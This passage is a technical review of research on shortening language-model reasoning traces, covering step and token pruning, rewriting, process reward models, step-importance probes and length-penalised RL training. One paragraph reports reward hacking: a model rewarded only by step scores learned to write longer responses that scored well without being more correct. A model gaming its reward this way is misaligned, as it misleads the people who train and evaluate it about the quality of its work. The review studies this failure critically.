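Attention seems to do much worse here than it did for Lan and colleagues, but they scored whole steps and then repaired the text. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of score from the choice of unit. They pruned traces with LLMLingua-2, entropy and surprise, deleting either whole steps or single tokens, and trained student models on the pruned traces.

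One set had 5,000 short traces on general questions, and another had long mathematical traces. The researchers tested the main student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics and on two "general" benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which contain science and other academic questions.

The next table gives the main student's accuracy in mathematics after training on short traces. Its accuracy after training on the unpruned versions was 67.1%. The paper appears to have swapped the step and token columns in its results, since the figures labelled as step pruning match those of a separate token-pruning test. The table here swaps them back.

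| Score | Steps deleted, 70% kept | Steps deleted, 50% kept | Tokens deleted, 70% kept | Tokens deleted, 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMLingua-2 | 61.7 | 50.1 | 59.4 | 49.0 |
| Entropy | 58.3 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Surprise | 58.5 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 33.3 |

The choice of score made a difference of about 5 points when the researchers deleted half of the steps, and up to 18 points when they deleted half of the tokens. The number of steps deleted mattered more than the score, since deleting half lowered performance by at least 17 points whichever score they used. The drop also depended on the student model. A Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion parameters lost only 2 points when the researchers used entropy to choose which half of the steps to delete.

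The differences at token level come largely from which tokens each score removes. With a 30% deletion target, each score removed the following shares of each category.

| Score | Numbers, operators and logical words | Common function words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMLingua-2 | 15% | 54% | 11% |
| Entropy | 30% | 29% | 21% |
| Surprise | 30% | 28% | 21% |

Pruning by entropy or surprise did not specially protect mathematical symbols. In an example from the paper, a 1 kg mass accelerates from 2 to 6 metres per second. Entropy pruning harmlessly deleted the word "energy" after "kinetic", but it also deleted the 2 in the initial speed and the calculation 18 − 2 = 16. These numbers are predictable because they come from the question or earlier lines. LLMLingua-2 kept them and deleted most of the small words.

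Lyu and colleagues then prevented surprise pruning from deleting any symbols. With a 50% target, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 60.8%, well above LLMLingua-2. Part of this gain may come from deleting less text, since the target applied only to words that weren't symbols. *CtrlCoT* is still right that LLMLingua-2 loses symbols. At the 50% target, LLMLingua-2 deleted 32% of them, though the other two scores deleted more.

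### Whether the scores agree on what to keep

Lyu and colleagues attribute the similar results at step level to all three scores finding the same "reasoning backbone". They report that the sets of steps that two scores keep overlap by 70–80%, measured as the number of steps both scores keep divided by the number at least one keeps.

Their own figures support this only for entropy and surprise, which both come from the model's token probabilities. The last column shows the overlap expected if two methods each keep a share *k* of the steps at random, which is about *k*/(2 − *k*).

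| Steps deleted | Entropy and surprise | Entropy and LLMLingua-2 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The steps kept by entropy and LLMLingua-2 overlap about as much as two random selections would. The overlap of 0.75 looks high only because each score deletes just 10% of the steps. The data suggest that students can learn about equally well from quite different selections of steps, not that the selections share a backbone. The study doesn't report accuracy after random step deletion, which would show whether any of the scores helps at this level of pruning.

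Steps containing phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" were also no safer to remove than other steps, although many researchers regard them as the obvious ones to cut. They made up 30% of the steps in the long traces. Lyu and colleagues made surprise pruning delete more of these steps and LLMLingua-2 fewer, while keeping the total number of deletions the same, and accuracy in mathematics changed by less than 2 points in all four comparisons.

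### Why accuracy after pruning is weak evidence

If accuracy stays level after pruning, the remaining text was enough for that model on those problems. The deleted steps may still have contributed to the original answer, as *s3* and *s4* did in the pens trace, even though either one alone can be removed. In a long trace with many repetitions, a very large number of selections could pass the test, including some with few steps in common.

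A pruned trace may also still state the answer, so a model that reads it can copy the result. Every pruned version of the kinetic-energy example ends with the line "The final answer is: 16". The pruning test of interventional step credit prevented such copying by hiding the step that states the answer.

Training also changes the model, which makes the results harder to interpret. A student may learn to do a missing step without writing it out, or it may already have known how to solve the problem. Lyu and colleagues don't report their students' accuracy before training, so unchanged accuracy after pruning could mean that pruning preserved the useful steps or that the traces taught the student little. A drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because broken sentences can harm a student even if the deleted words contributed nothing to the original answer.

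### Rewriting instead of deleting

Rewriting can shorten a trace without leaving gaps. TokenSqueeze, for instance, condenses the wording within steps while keeping the line of reasoning. Lyu and colleagues compared four degrees of rewriting, all by Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- Removing redundant words but keeping every step in order
- Editing, deleting or merging individual steps
- Keeping only the key information, which often fuses several steps
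- Replacing the whole trace with a new one in a fixed format, such as analysis, approach and summary

The table shows accuracy for the main student, trained on short traces with a target of half the original length.

| Rewriting | Mathematics | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 35.4 |
| Redundant words removed | 68.1 | 38.2 |
| Steps edited | 58.8 | 40.6 |
| Steps fused | 58.0 | 22.9 |
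| Trace replaced | 49.4 | 43.4 |

In mathematics, accuracy fell as the rewriting became more extensive. One student model trained on replaced traces had to add the values of (3*x* − 2)/(*x* − 2) at *x* = −2, −1 and 0. It correctly identified that the expression is undefined at *x* = 2, but then treated all three values as undefined and never substituted the numbers. The student model trained on traces with only redundant words removed calculated each value and got the correct sum, 14/3.

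The advantage of keeping every step remains when the traces are similar in length. The comparison above wasn't quite fair, because removing redundant words left 76% of the original length despite a target of half, while editing and fusing left about 60%. When the researchers asked for milder editing and fusing, those traces kept 76–78% of their length, and accuracy was 61.5% for editing and 60.7% for fusing.

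On general questions, replacing the trace gave the best result in the table. Lyu and colleagues suggest that these questions allow many valid explanations, so a rewrite can remove noise without breaking a chain of exact values. But the results were erratic, with fusing steps giving 43.0% at the mildest target, 22.9% at half length, and 34.2% at an even shorter target. It seems safer to conclude that general questions tolerate extensive rewriting than that they benefit from it.

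### Students that still write at length

Training on shorter traces doesn't guarantee shorter output. With the short traces, students' replies became shorter roughly in line with their training data, but with the long traces the link was much weaker. The main student, trained on long traces that Gemini had fused with a target of half the length, wrote 31% more tokens on mathematics problems than the student trained on the full traces. Its accuracy was also lower (21.2% versus 27.1%). Deleting half of the steps worked better, with students writing 60–72% as much as the student trained on the full traces.

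Lyu and colleagues attribute the extra length to verbose habits that persist despite concise training data. But these students trained only on the compressed versions, so any such habit must have come from elsewhere. A student may also keep writing until it reaches the token limit because its reasoning has broken down. Another result from Lyu and colleagues fits this explanation. When they used surprise to delete 30% of the tokens from short traces, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student's mathematics score fell from 75.3% to 15.8%, and its replies became 37% longer.

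## Whether importance shows in a step's text or in the model's activations

Entropy, attention and gradient scores all require access to a model's internals. A simpler approach would be to have a person or another language model read the trace and mark the steps that matter. Readers can often judge a step's validity (whether it is correct), but this differs from its usefulness (whether it helps the model reach the answer).

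In the pens problem, "Twelve is an even number" is valid but useless. A false step can be useful. Suppose a weaker model usually multiplies 12 by 2 and answers 24 euros, so it reaches 8 in 30% of runs. In one run it writes "12 pens make 3 groups of 3". This is false, but the model has started to group the pens. In many rollouts from this point, it calculates that 3 groups hold only 9 pens and corrects the number of groups to 4. If the chance of reaching 8 rises from 30% to 60%, the false step has an advantage of 0.30.

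### How process reward models learn to score steps

A process reward model reads a question and a partial solution and scores the latest step. Developers use these scores to choose among several solutions, guide a search, or reward a model during training. The scores depend on the labels the process reward model learned from, which come from people or from rollouts.

The best-known set of human labels is PRM800K, which has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, according to the survey *Trust but Verify!* (2025). The labelling instructions in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) considered usefulness. A step was "neutral" if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, "positive" if it also made progress towards the solution, and "negative" otherwise. In the first phase of labelling, people extended solutions one step at a time, and many solutions ended up in long runs of neutral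 steps that sounded reasonable but made almost no progress.

In the second phase, which supplied about 95% of the data, people labelled finished solutions and stopped at the first negative step. These labels can't show that a wrong step led to a useful correction, because nobody labelled the correction.

The distinction between neutral and positive steps can also disappear when developers turn labels into scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines a step's reward as the probability that it contains no error, and a solution's score as the product of these probabilities. If each of the four steps in the pens trace gets 0.99, the solution scores 0.96. Adding the neutral step "Twelve is an even number" at 0.99 lowers the score to 0.95. Adding a false step at 0.05 instead lowers the score to 0.05, even if the next step corrects the mistake.

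Labels from rollouts measure success directly, but most methods can run only a few rollouts per step. In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) estimate that the about 4 million such labels in Math-Shepherd required 35.6 million completions, at eight per step.

If a step's label is the success rate after it, the label describes the whole prefix. In the pens trace, *s1* would get 0.96, although its advantage is zero. Almost any valid step scores well in a solution that is already likely to succeed. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) instead divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it and labels the step positive if the ratio is high enough. For a first step, or one that follows a prefix with no successful rollouts, the success rate after the step must be at least 0.5. Human reviewers checked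 450 of these labels and changed 46.

*MedCoast* (2026) also rewards shorter solutions. It builds a tree of possible solutions and scores each step by combining the share of correct endings below it with the ratio of the step's depth to the depth of its nearest correct ending. A step at depth 2 whose nearest correct ending is at depth 4 has a ratio of 0.50. A useless step at the same depth that pushes the correct ending back to depth 5 has a ratio of 0.40, so it scores lower even if the same share of the endings below it are correct.

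### Pruning with process reward models

In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) tested whether process reward models and similar evaluators detect unnecessary steps. They added valid but unnecessary steps to 7,473 worked solutions to grade-school problems and compared the evaluators with their own score, CAID. CAID uses four signals: a step's similarity to the previous step, its similarity to the question, how surprising its wording is for its length, and how much it changes a numerical summary of the text so far.

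The table gives the percentage of steps that each method left unchanged.

| Type of step | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | ReasonEval-34B | CAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 84 | 78 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 89 | 73 | 2 |
| One step split into many | 91 | 76 | 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 87 | 38 | 2 |
| Irrelevant fact | 90 | 3 | 16 |
| Original steps | 95–96 | 91–96 | 48–58 |

The Qwen model kept nearly everything. ReasonEval removed most irrelevant facts but kept most copies, although it has a separate score for redundancy. CAID's result for copies is less impressive than it looks, because comparing each step with the previous one always catches an exact copy placed next to the original. It also flagged about half of the original steps, but marked 98.5% of those for merging rather than deletion.

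Lee and Yu then used CAID to compress solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their pipeline, PACE, deletes steps that are repetitive or unrelated to the question, and has a language model rewrite wordy steps and merge them into earlier ones. It then removes the final answer and has the model answer again from the compressed solution. They repeated this with two process reward models in place of CAID.

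| Scorer | Tokens saved | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0% | 82.0% |
| CAID | 31% | 81.1% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 6% | 83.0% |

The process reward models removed little text because most of the steps were valid. This is good evidence that validity scores, used in the ordinary way, are poor at identifying unnecessary text. However, a stricter cutoff would have removed more, and the table doesn't show accuracy at equal savings.

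It is also weak evidence that CAID measures contribution. None of its four signals tests whether the answer depends on the step, and much of its success comes from rewriting. When Lee and Yu deleted the steps that made little progress instead of merging them, accuracy fell by 5.4 points. Those steps were wordy, but accuracy still depended on some of their content.

### Scoring a prefix by its gain

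Zhou, Cao and Ye train a model to predict usefulness instead of validity. They define the gain of a prefix *p* for a model as

gain(*p*) = *q*(*p*) − *q*(no prefix)

where *q* is the probability that the model solves the problem. They estimate it with six small "student" models, each of which continues every prefix eight times. After adjusting for differences in the spread of each student's gains, they average the results. They then train a 4-billion-parameter model, the Prefix Utility Model, to predict which of two prefixes for the same problem has the higher average gain.

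Subtracting the success rate without a prefix is meant to separate a prefix's usefulness from the difficulty of the problem. But for two prefixes of the same problem,

gain(*p1*) − gain(*p2*) = *q*(*p1*) − *q*(*p2*)

The rate without a prefix cancels out, so the model learns from comparisons of ordinary values, averaged over six students. Any improvement over value-based methods must come mostly from other parts of the procedure, such as using several students, discarding pairs on which they disagree, or training on comparisons instead of absolute scores.

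The improvement was large. Zhou, Cao and Ye used the scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding each new segment by how much it raised the score of the prefix. They did the same with scores from an ordinary process reward model and from PQM, which predicts values. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics problems.

| Source of step scores | Step scores only | Step scores and final-answer reward |
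|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 47.9 | 53.6 |
| PQM | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Prefix Utility Model | 57.2 | 58.1 |
| None (GRPO) | – | 55.2 |

When the only reward was step scores from the process reward model or PQM, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The model had learned to write longer responses that earned high step scores but weren't correct more often. Rewarding valid but useless steps would be expected to cause this failure, but it also happened with PQM, so it isn't limited to validity scores. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate validity from usefulness, because the process reward model was trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which come from rollouts.

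A step's usefulness also depends on which model continues the solution. On average, gain changed along a solution in much the same way across students, but their gains on individual prefixes were only moderately similar. A version that gave more weight to weak students worked better with a weak model, and one that gave more weight to strong students worked better with a strong model. The text of a step alone may therefore not be enough to judge its usefulness.

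### Whether readers can find the consequential steps

Du and colleagues tested this by asking language models to pick out the steps that the researchers had labelled as consequential using advantage. The traces came mainly from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off. The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge read the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and estimated that step's advantage. The researchers also trained "critics" from the same four models, using rollout results from other traces.

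Only about 2% of steps were consequential, so a judge could be right about 98% of the time by labeling every step inconsequential. The researchers therefore ranked the steps by predicted importance and measured precision, the share of steps above a given cutoff that are consequential. Their main score, PR-AUC, in effect averages precision over every possible cutoff. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02.

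Even a perfect reader would score below 1 because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. To estimate the best achievable score, or noise ceiling, Du and colleagues ranked the steps using half of the rollouts and tested this ranking against labels from the other half. The ceiling was about 0.6, and the best untrained judge scored 0.065. Du and colleagues also had judges estimate the probability of the final answer before and after each step, and used the difference to measure the step's importance. No judge did better than chance with this method.

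Training helped, but much more for incorrect traces than for correct ones.

| | Incorrect traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' PR-AUC | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Critics' precision for the top 0.5% of steps | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Ceiling for the top 0.5% | about 61% | 72% |

The critics reached about half the ceiling on incorrect traces and 10–20% of it on correct ones. The largest critics did little better than the smallest. The same gap appeared in traces from Qwen3-8B, so it isn't limited to one weak model.

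### Why incorrect traces were easier

Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to recognise than the key steps of a correct solution. They also acknowledge a less interesting possible explanation: in incorrect traces, the steps that were most often consequential were those stating a final answer, which are easy to spot.

A critic can find such steps without understanding the reasoning, because it is given the full response and can look for where the final answer first appears. Writing that answer down can greatly increase the chance of ending with it in an incorrect trace, since the model might otherwise have given many other answers. It often changes little in a correct trace, because the answer was already likely.

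The way Du and colleagues labelled steps counts against this explanation. They dropped the measurements for the step that gives the final answer and for all later steps, so the easy cases would have to be earlier statements of an answer, such as "So the total is 6" a few lines before the formal conclusion.

Changing the target gives some evidence for it. When the researchers measured each step's effect on the probability of a correct answer, instead of the answer the model gave, the gap disappeared. Relative to chance, critics did at least as well on correct traces as on incorrect ones. If critics were good at recognising mistakes, they would probably keep their advantage on incorrect traces, since a mistake should lower the probability of a correct answer. But many incorrect traces had a low probability of success from the start, so even an obvious mistake could not lower it much.

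The answer-statement explanation seems at least as plausible as the one about obvious mistakes. Scoring the critics again without any step that states an answer would help decide between them. Either way, the critics did poorly on correct traces, which are the ones developers most often prune. The experiment tested only language models as readers, so it doesn't show how well a mathematician would do.

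### Probes for important steps

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for each step's importance in the model's activations. They studied five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on two sets of competition problems. They kept only correct traces on problems that the model usually failed without reasoning. They also removed steps that stated the answer or were enough on their own to produce it, and cut each trace at the point where the model could already answer.

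They then searched for a small core of steps that still led to the correct answer. The remaining text had to produce the right forced answer in at least four of five attempts, and its probability under the model couldn't fall too low. They tried removing steps in an order set by a gradient score. They labeled steps "removable" if this score excluded them at the outset, and "important" if they survived all further attempts. Steps removed in between got no label, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

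The core contained 18–31% of the shortened trace. It was larger, at 31–43%, when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the order of removal by reading the text. Even a random order left a smaller core than Gemini's order did in all ten combinations of model and problem set, at 22–33%.

Nikankin and colleagues averaged the model's activations over the tokens of each labelled step, then trained a probe on these averages to predict whether a step was important or removable. The two labels were equally common, so guessing would be right half the time.

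| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations, with the preceding text | 80–84% |
| Probe on activations, step read alone (harder problem set) | 57–73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the full trace | 60% or less |

A step's activations can't depend on later text, so they predict whether the step will be removable before the model writes what follows. The large drop without the preceding text also shows that the step's wording alone is not enough to predict this. In one set of examples, "Let's compute vectors" was important, while the correct equation "13/9 = 52/36" was removable.

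To check whether the probe had merely learned to reproduce the gradient score, which also comes from the model's internal calculations, the researchers made new labels by removing steps in random order. Accuracy was still 75–83%, so the probe had learned something about removability itself. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers reported the best test result from any point in training and appear to have split the data by step, so steps from one trace could be in both the training and test sets.

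When a different model was given the same trace, a new probe trained on that model's activations predicted the original labels about as well as the original probe. But when the researchers mapped one model's activations onto another's and reused an existing probe, accuracy fell to 50–70%. The models seem to draw similar distinctions between steps but represent them differently, although the mapping may also have lost information that the probes needed.

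*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, an ICML 2026 paper, trains probes on a different kind of label, the importance of a sentence under resampling, which Bogdan and colleagues measured with rollouts. It reports that small probes can reliably identify important sentences with a tiny fraction of the compute. It also argues that this success is evidence that resampling measures a real property of the model's computation rather than an artefact of the procedure. The success does rule out labels that are pure noise, but a probe can also learn a consistent bias, for example if the procedure always underrates calculations. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise when a model has settled on its answer. These also worked on unfamiliar tasks, but they locate a stage of the trace and don't score each step.

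### Whether the findings conflict

A model calculates its activations from the text, so they can't contain anything about a trace that its text and the model's parameters don't already determine. Activations that predict importance therefore don't show that the text hides it. The transfer result illustrates this, since a model that didn't write the trace could read it and form activations that predicted importance. The critics used by Du and colleagues work in nearly the same way. Each is a language model that reads the trace, with a small added component that turns its final activations into a score. Their input also included the later steps and the answer, which the probes didn't have.

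Training accounts for part of the difference. Gemini received only instructions, while the probes learned from thousands of labelled steps. Nikankin and colleagues also trained ModernBERT, a much smaller language model, to classify steps from their text. It classified them better with the context than without it, but still worse than the probes did.

The two studies also define importance differently. Nikankin and colleagues count a step as important if the other steps don't lead to the answer without it, but such a step can still have an advantage of zero. Whether a step can be removed may be easier to predict than its advantage, because it depends largely on whether the step adds a result that the rest of the text lacks. Advantage depends on what else the model might have written, which the trace doesn't show.

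The scores aren't comparable either. Suppose a probe classifies 80% of both kinds of step correctly, but only 2% of steps are important, as in Du and colleagues' traces. Of every 1,000 steps, it would flag 16 of the 20 important ones and 196 of the others. Only 7.5% of the flagged steps would be important, which is close to the critics' weak results on correct traces. A probe with 80% accuracy on a balanced set could therefore still be of little use for finding rare turning points. Training critics and probes on the same advantage labels, and testing them on the same traces, would show whether activations predict importance better than text does.

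*State over Tokens* (2025) suggests why plain reading may fail. It argues that the tokens of a trace store the state of a calculation and should not be read as an English explanation of the model's reasoning. The model needs this stored state because it starts a new round of computation for every token. In the pens trace, "12 pens make 4 groups of 3" stores the number 4 for the multiplication that follows.

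Altering the numbers in a trace often changes the answer, so the argument goes too far if it implies that the text's ordinary meaning is irrelevant. But a reader who correctly identifies the stored 4 still can't tell how much the model needed it, because that depends on what the model can compute without writing it down.

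## Shorter reasoning against correct answers

Developers can shorten traces without scoring any steps. They can make the reward depend on length as well as correctness, and let training determine what to leave out. But the model may also learn to skip reasoning that it sometimes needs.

### Why outcome rewards allow long traces

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct trace of 10,000 tokens gets the same reward as a correct trace of 500. A second check that corrects one answer in a hundred raises the average reward, and the other 99 checks aren't penalized. GRPO gives every step in a trace the same credit, so it reinforces steps that contribute nothing to the answer along with useful ones.

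The way GRPO averages its updates can add to the length of traces. Zhou and colleagues use a version that averages each trace's update over its tokens, so a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens receives half as much penalty per token as a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. This favours long traces on problems the model usually fails.

Zhai and colleagues make a much stronger claim, which they present as a theorem. They imagine a problem that requires *K* units of progress. At each step, the model can try to advance, idle or stop. An attempt to advance succeeds with probability *p* and adds one unit, while idling adds nothing. The reward *R* is 1 if the model has at least *K* units when it stops, and 0 otherwise. If *T* is the number of steps, training maximises

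average *R* − *λ* × average *T*

There is no penalty on length when *λ* = 0. According to the theorem, no policy (a rule for choosing the next action) with a finite average *T* can then be optimal. The argument is that such a policy must sometimes stop too early, so a policy that keeps trying would get more reward.

This fails if the model can detect when it has made enough progress. Suppose *K* = 2 and *p* = 0.5. A policy that attempts to advance until its second success and then stops always earns the full reward, so no policy can earn more. It needs *K*/*p* = 4 attempts on average, which is finite.

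The paper allows this policy because it lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far. Its proof even relies on a similar policy, which continues until it has *K* successes. The mistake is to treat the number of successes as if the model had fixed its number of attempts in advance. A model that stops at its second success has exactly two successes, however many attempts it made.

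The theorem is more accurate for a model that can't tell whether its attempts succeeded. With *K* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, such a model still fails with probability 1/2^*n* after *n* attempts, so another attempt always helps. But with ten attempts the model succeeds 99.9% of the time, and an eleventh adds only 0.05 percentage points. Such a small benefit would have little effect on training.

Real models can check their work, though imperfectly, so they fall between these cases, and the theorem doesn't show that they must overthink. Still, a reward that ignores length gives the same score to a model that stops after 4 steps and to one that continues for another 400 without changing its answer.

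Outcome rewards can even shorten traces. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and no length penalty. Its average response on MATH-500 fell from 1,684 to 641 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 44.6% to 72.2%. Training still discouraged very long responses, because a response that hadn't finished after 8,192 tokens could not earn a reward.

### Whether more thinking can lower accuracy

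The theorem also assumes that a model never loses progress, but in practice a model can find the right answer and then abandon it. Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's 450 responses to MATH-500 problems into ten equal groups by length. The table compares the most accurate group with the group of longest responses.

| Model | Accuracy of the best group | Average words | Accuracy of the longest group | Average words |
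|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 246 | 44.4% | 4,525 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 91.1% | 599 | 24.4% | 4,727 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.3% | 972 | 73.3% | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100% | 652 | 84.4% | 8,898 |

These differences don't show that the extra words caused the errors, since hard problems lead to both long traces and wrong answers. Zhai and colleagues also report a limit of 8,192 tokens, so some long traces may have failed because they reached it. It isn't clear that the limit applied to every model, because 8,898 words would not normally fit within it.

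A better test is to vary the amount of reasoning on the same questions. In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B an empty thinking section, so it went straight to its reply. Its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 79.4% on MATH-500 and from 90.2% to 87.0% on grade-school problems. Thinking therefore helped this model on average, and more so on the harder set.

Reasoning can also lower accuracy. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) describes experiments on more than 23 million logic statements. Reasoning traces helped when the problems were varied and took only a few steps. When the problems had little variety and required many steps, models that answered directly beat reasoning models by as much as 50 percentage points. The proposed explanation is that a long trace dilutes the information the model needs. These results are strong evidence that more reasoning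 can hurt, but they come from a specialised set of logic tasks.

Most tests of recent commercial models instead measure how much they can do within a small token budget. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared models on four mathematics benchmarks, mostly with a budget of about 2,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 69.6% with an average of 987 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.3% with 1,221, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.4% with 1,586.

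On the AIME 2025 problems, Gemini averaged 2,020 tokens and scored 10%, while Kimi K2 averaged 2,048 and solved none. Averages so close to the token limit suggest that most of these responses were cut off before reaching an answer. The comparison shows that verbose models do badly under a tight limit, but not whether their longer reasoning would have produced more correct answers under a higher one.

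### Token caps and length penalties

The simplest way to train for brevity is to cap the number of tokens. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 only if a correct answer appears within the first *L* tokens. They trained each of three models in rounds, with *L* = 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000. After each round, they continued from the version with the shortest outputs, provided its accuracy on older AIME problems had fallen by no more than a tenth.

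| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% | 57.4% | 10,355 | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7% | 63.2% | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 82.4% | 8,763 | 4,494 |

The distilled model had only learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it could still benefit from reinforcement learning. The other two models had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and both lost accuracy. The distilled model's small gain may therefore have come from the training itself, and might have been larger without the cap.

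A cap puts no price on length until the model reaches the limit, and then makes even a correct answer worthless. A length penalty is more gradual. Li and colleagues, who introduced interventional step credit, use the reward

reward = correct × (1 − 0.15 × sigmoid(*z*))

Here *correct* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the trace is longer than the average correct trace for the same question. The function sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A correct trace of average length scores 0.925, one a standard deviation longer scores 0.89, and one a standard deviation shorter scores 0.96. Every correct trace scores at least 0.85, which is higher than any wrong trace scores.

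Li and colleagues sample 16 traces per question and calculate each trace's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other 15 from its own reward. Suppose all 16 are correct, with eight one standard deviation longer than average and eight one standard deviation shorter. The longer traces then get a reward of 0.89 and the shorter ones 0.96, which gives advantages of about −0.04 and +0.04. Training therefore makes the longer traces less likely even though they are correct.

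If one of the 16 traces were wrong, the average reward would fall by about 0.06, and the longer correct traces would get a positive advantage. The penalty therefore makes moderately long correct traces less likely only on questions the model nearly always solves. On harder questions, training still reinforces these traces, though less than shorter ones.

However, the penalty never disappears, because *z* depends on the current traces. As the model learns to write less, the average length falls, and a trace that used to be short becomes long by comparison. The penalty is also the same for every step of a trace. If a long version of the pens trace repeats its check three times, the grouping "12 pens make 4 groups of 3" receives the same −0.04 as the third repetition.

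### Penalising some steps more than others

Li and colleagues' training method, IGPO, adjusts these advantages with step credit. A separate model predicts whether each step would score in the top 40% for interventional credit. In correct traces, the method then applies two rules:

- If the trace has a positive advantage, low-credit steps receive only part of it (70% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 50% for one with 7 billion).
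- If the trace has a negative advantage, high-credit steps receive zero and low-credit steps receive all of it.

If the predictor labelled both steps correctly, the grouping in the long pens trace would now get an advantage of 0 and the repeated check would get −0.04. In wrong traces, every step still gets the same advantage.

The next table gives average results on six mathematics benchmarks. The whole-trace penalty is TLMRE, an earlier method that Li and colleagues based their reward on.

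| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 7,754 | 69.4% | 6,557 |
| Whole-trace penalty | 62.2% | 4,046 | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| IGPO | 62.9% | 3,319 | 73.9% | 2,491 |

The paper's headline figures are a saving of up to 62% of tokens on the larger model and a gain of up to 8.4 points of accuracy on the smaller one. The whole-trace penalty had already raised accuracy by 7.7 points on the smaller model and 4.3 on the larger. Compared with that penalty, IGPO saved another 18% of tokens on the smaller model and 41% on the larger, but added only 0.7 and 0.2 points of accuracy. A stronger whole-trace penalty would also have saved more tokens, and the table doesn't compare the methods at equal length.

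*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) evaluates each step by how it changes the model's prediction of the answer. This is close to a forced-answer gain, so it may undervalue steps that only prepare for later ones. Li and colleagues list its results on five of their six benchmarks. On average across those five, it cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's tokens by 62% and raised accuracy by 3.8 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it cut tokens by 47% and raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

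Both models scored about 4 points lower on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Differences in marking may explain this, since the untrained smaller model scored 48.6% on that benchmark in Li and colleagues' evaluation and 44.7% in Hou and colleagues'.

Zhou and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RECAP, the method that passes credit backward through a dependency graph, and another with a simple length penalty, under the same settings. On MATH-500, the two versions used nearly the same number of tokens on average (524 and 534), but the RECAP version reached 74.2% accuracy and the length-penalty version 70.2%. On grade-school problems, the RECAP version was 5.5 points more accurate and used a fifth fewer tokens.

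This is good evidence that the choice of steps matters, and the earlier test with shuffled credit also supports that conclusion. The advantage was smaller against penalties that adapt during training. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, two such penalties reached 88.3% and 88.5%, about a point above RECAP's 87.4%, but used about 30% more tokens.

Zeng and colleagues use a signal that takes less compute, called TokenProbe, which is calculated from the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. They subtract the response's average log-probability from each token's log-probability and divide by the standard deviation. Short stretches of text with high scores count as "core", and training discourages the remaining tokens when a correct response exceeds its length budget. For Qwen3-8B, one version of the method reduced the average response from 6,252 to 1,476 tokens and changed accuracy from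 61.9% to 62.7%.

TokenProbe protects the tokens the model was most confident about, whereas pruning by step entropy deletes the steps the model found most predictable. Despite these nearly opposite criteria, both papers report large savings with little loss of accuracy, which is another sign that very different selections can leave enough text to reach the answer.

### Separating brevity from extra training

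When training makes a model both briefer and more accurate, the gain in accuracy could come from the extra training on mathematics rather than from the removal of harmful text. The obvious control is to repeat the training with the same problems, number of updates and token limit, but without any reward for brevity. Zeng and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both report such a run.

| Model and test | Original | GRPO without a length term | Method that rewards brevity |
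|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, four benchmarks | 40.7%, 5,890 tokens | 42.3%, 4,461 tokens | TokenProbe: 42.3%, 2,023 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 44.6%, 1,684 tokens | 72.2%, 641 tokens | RECAP: 74.2%, 524 tokens |
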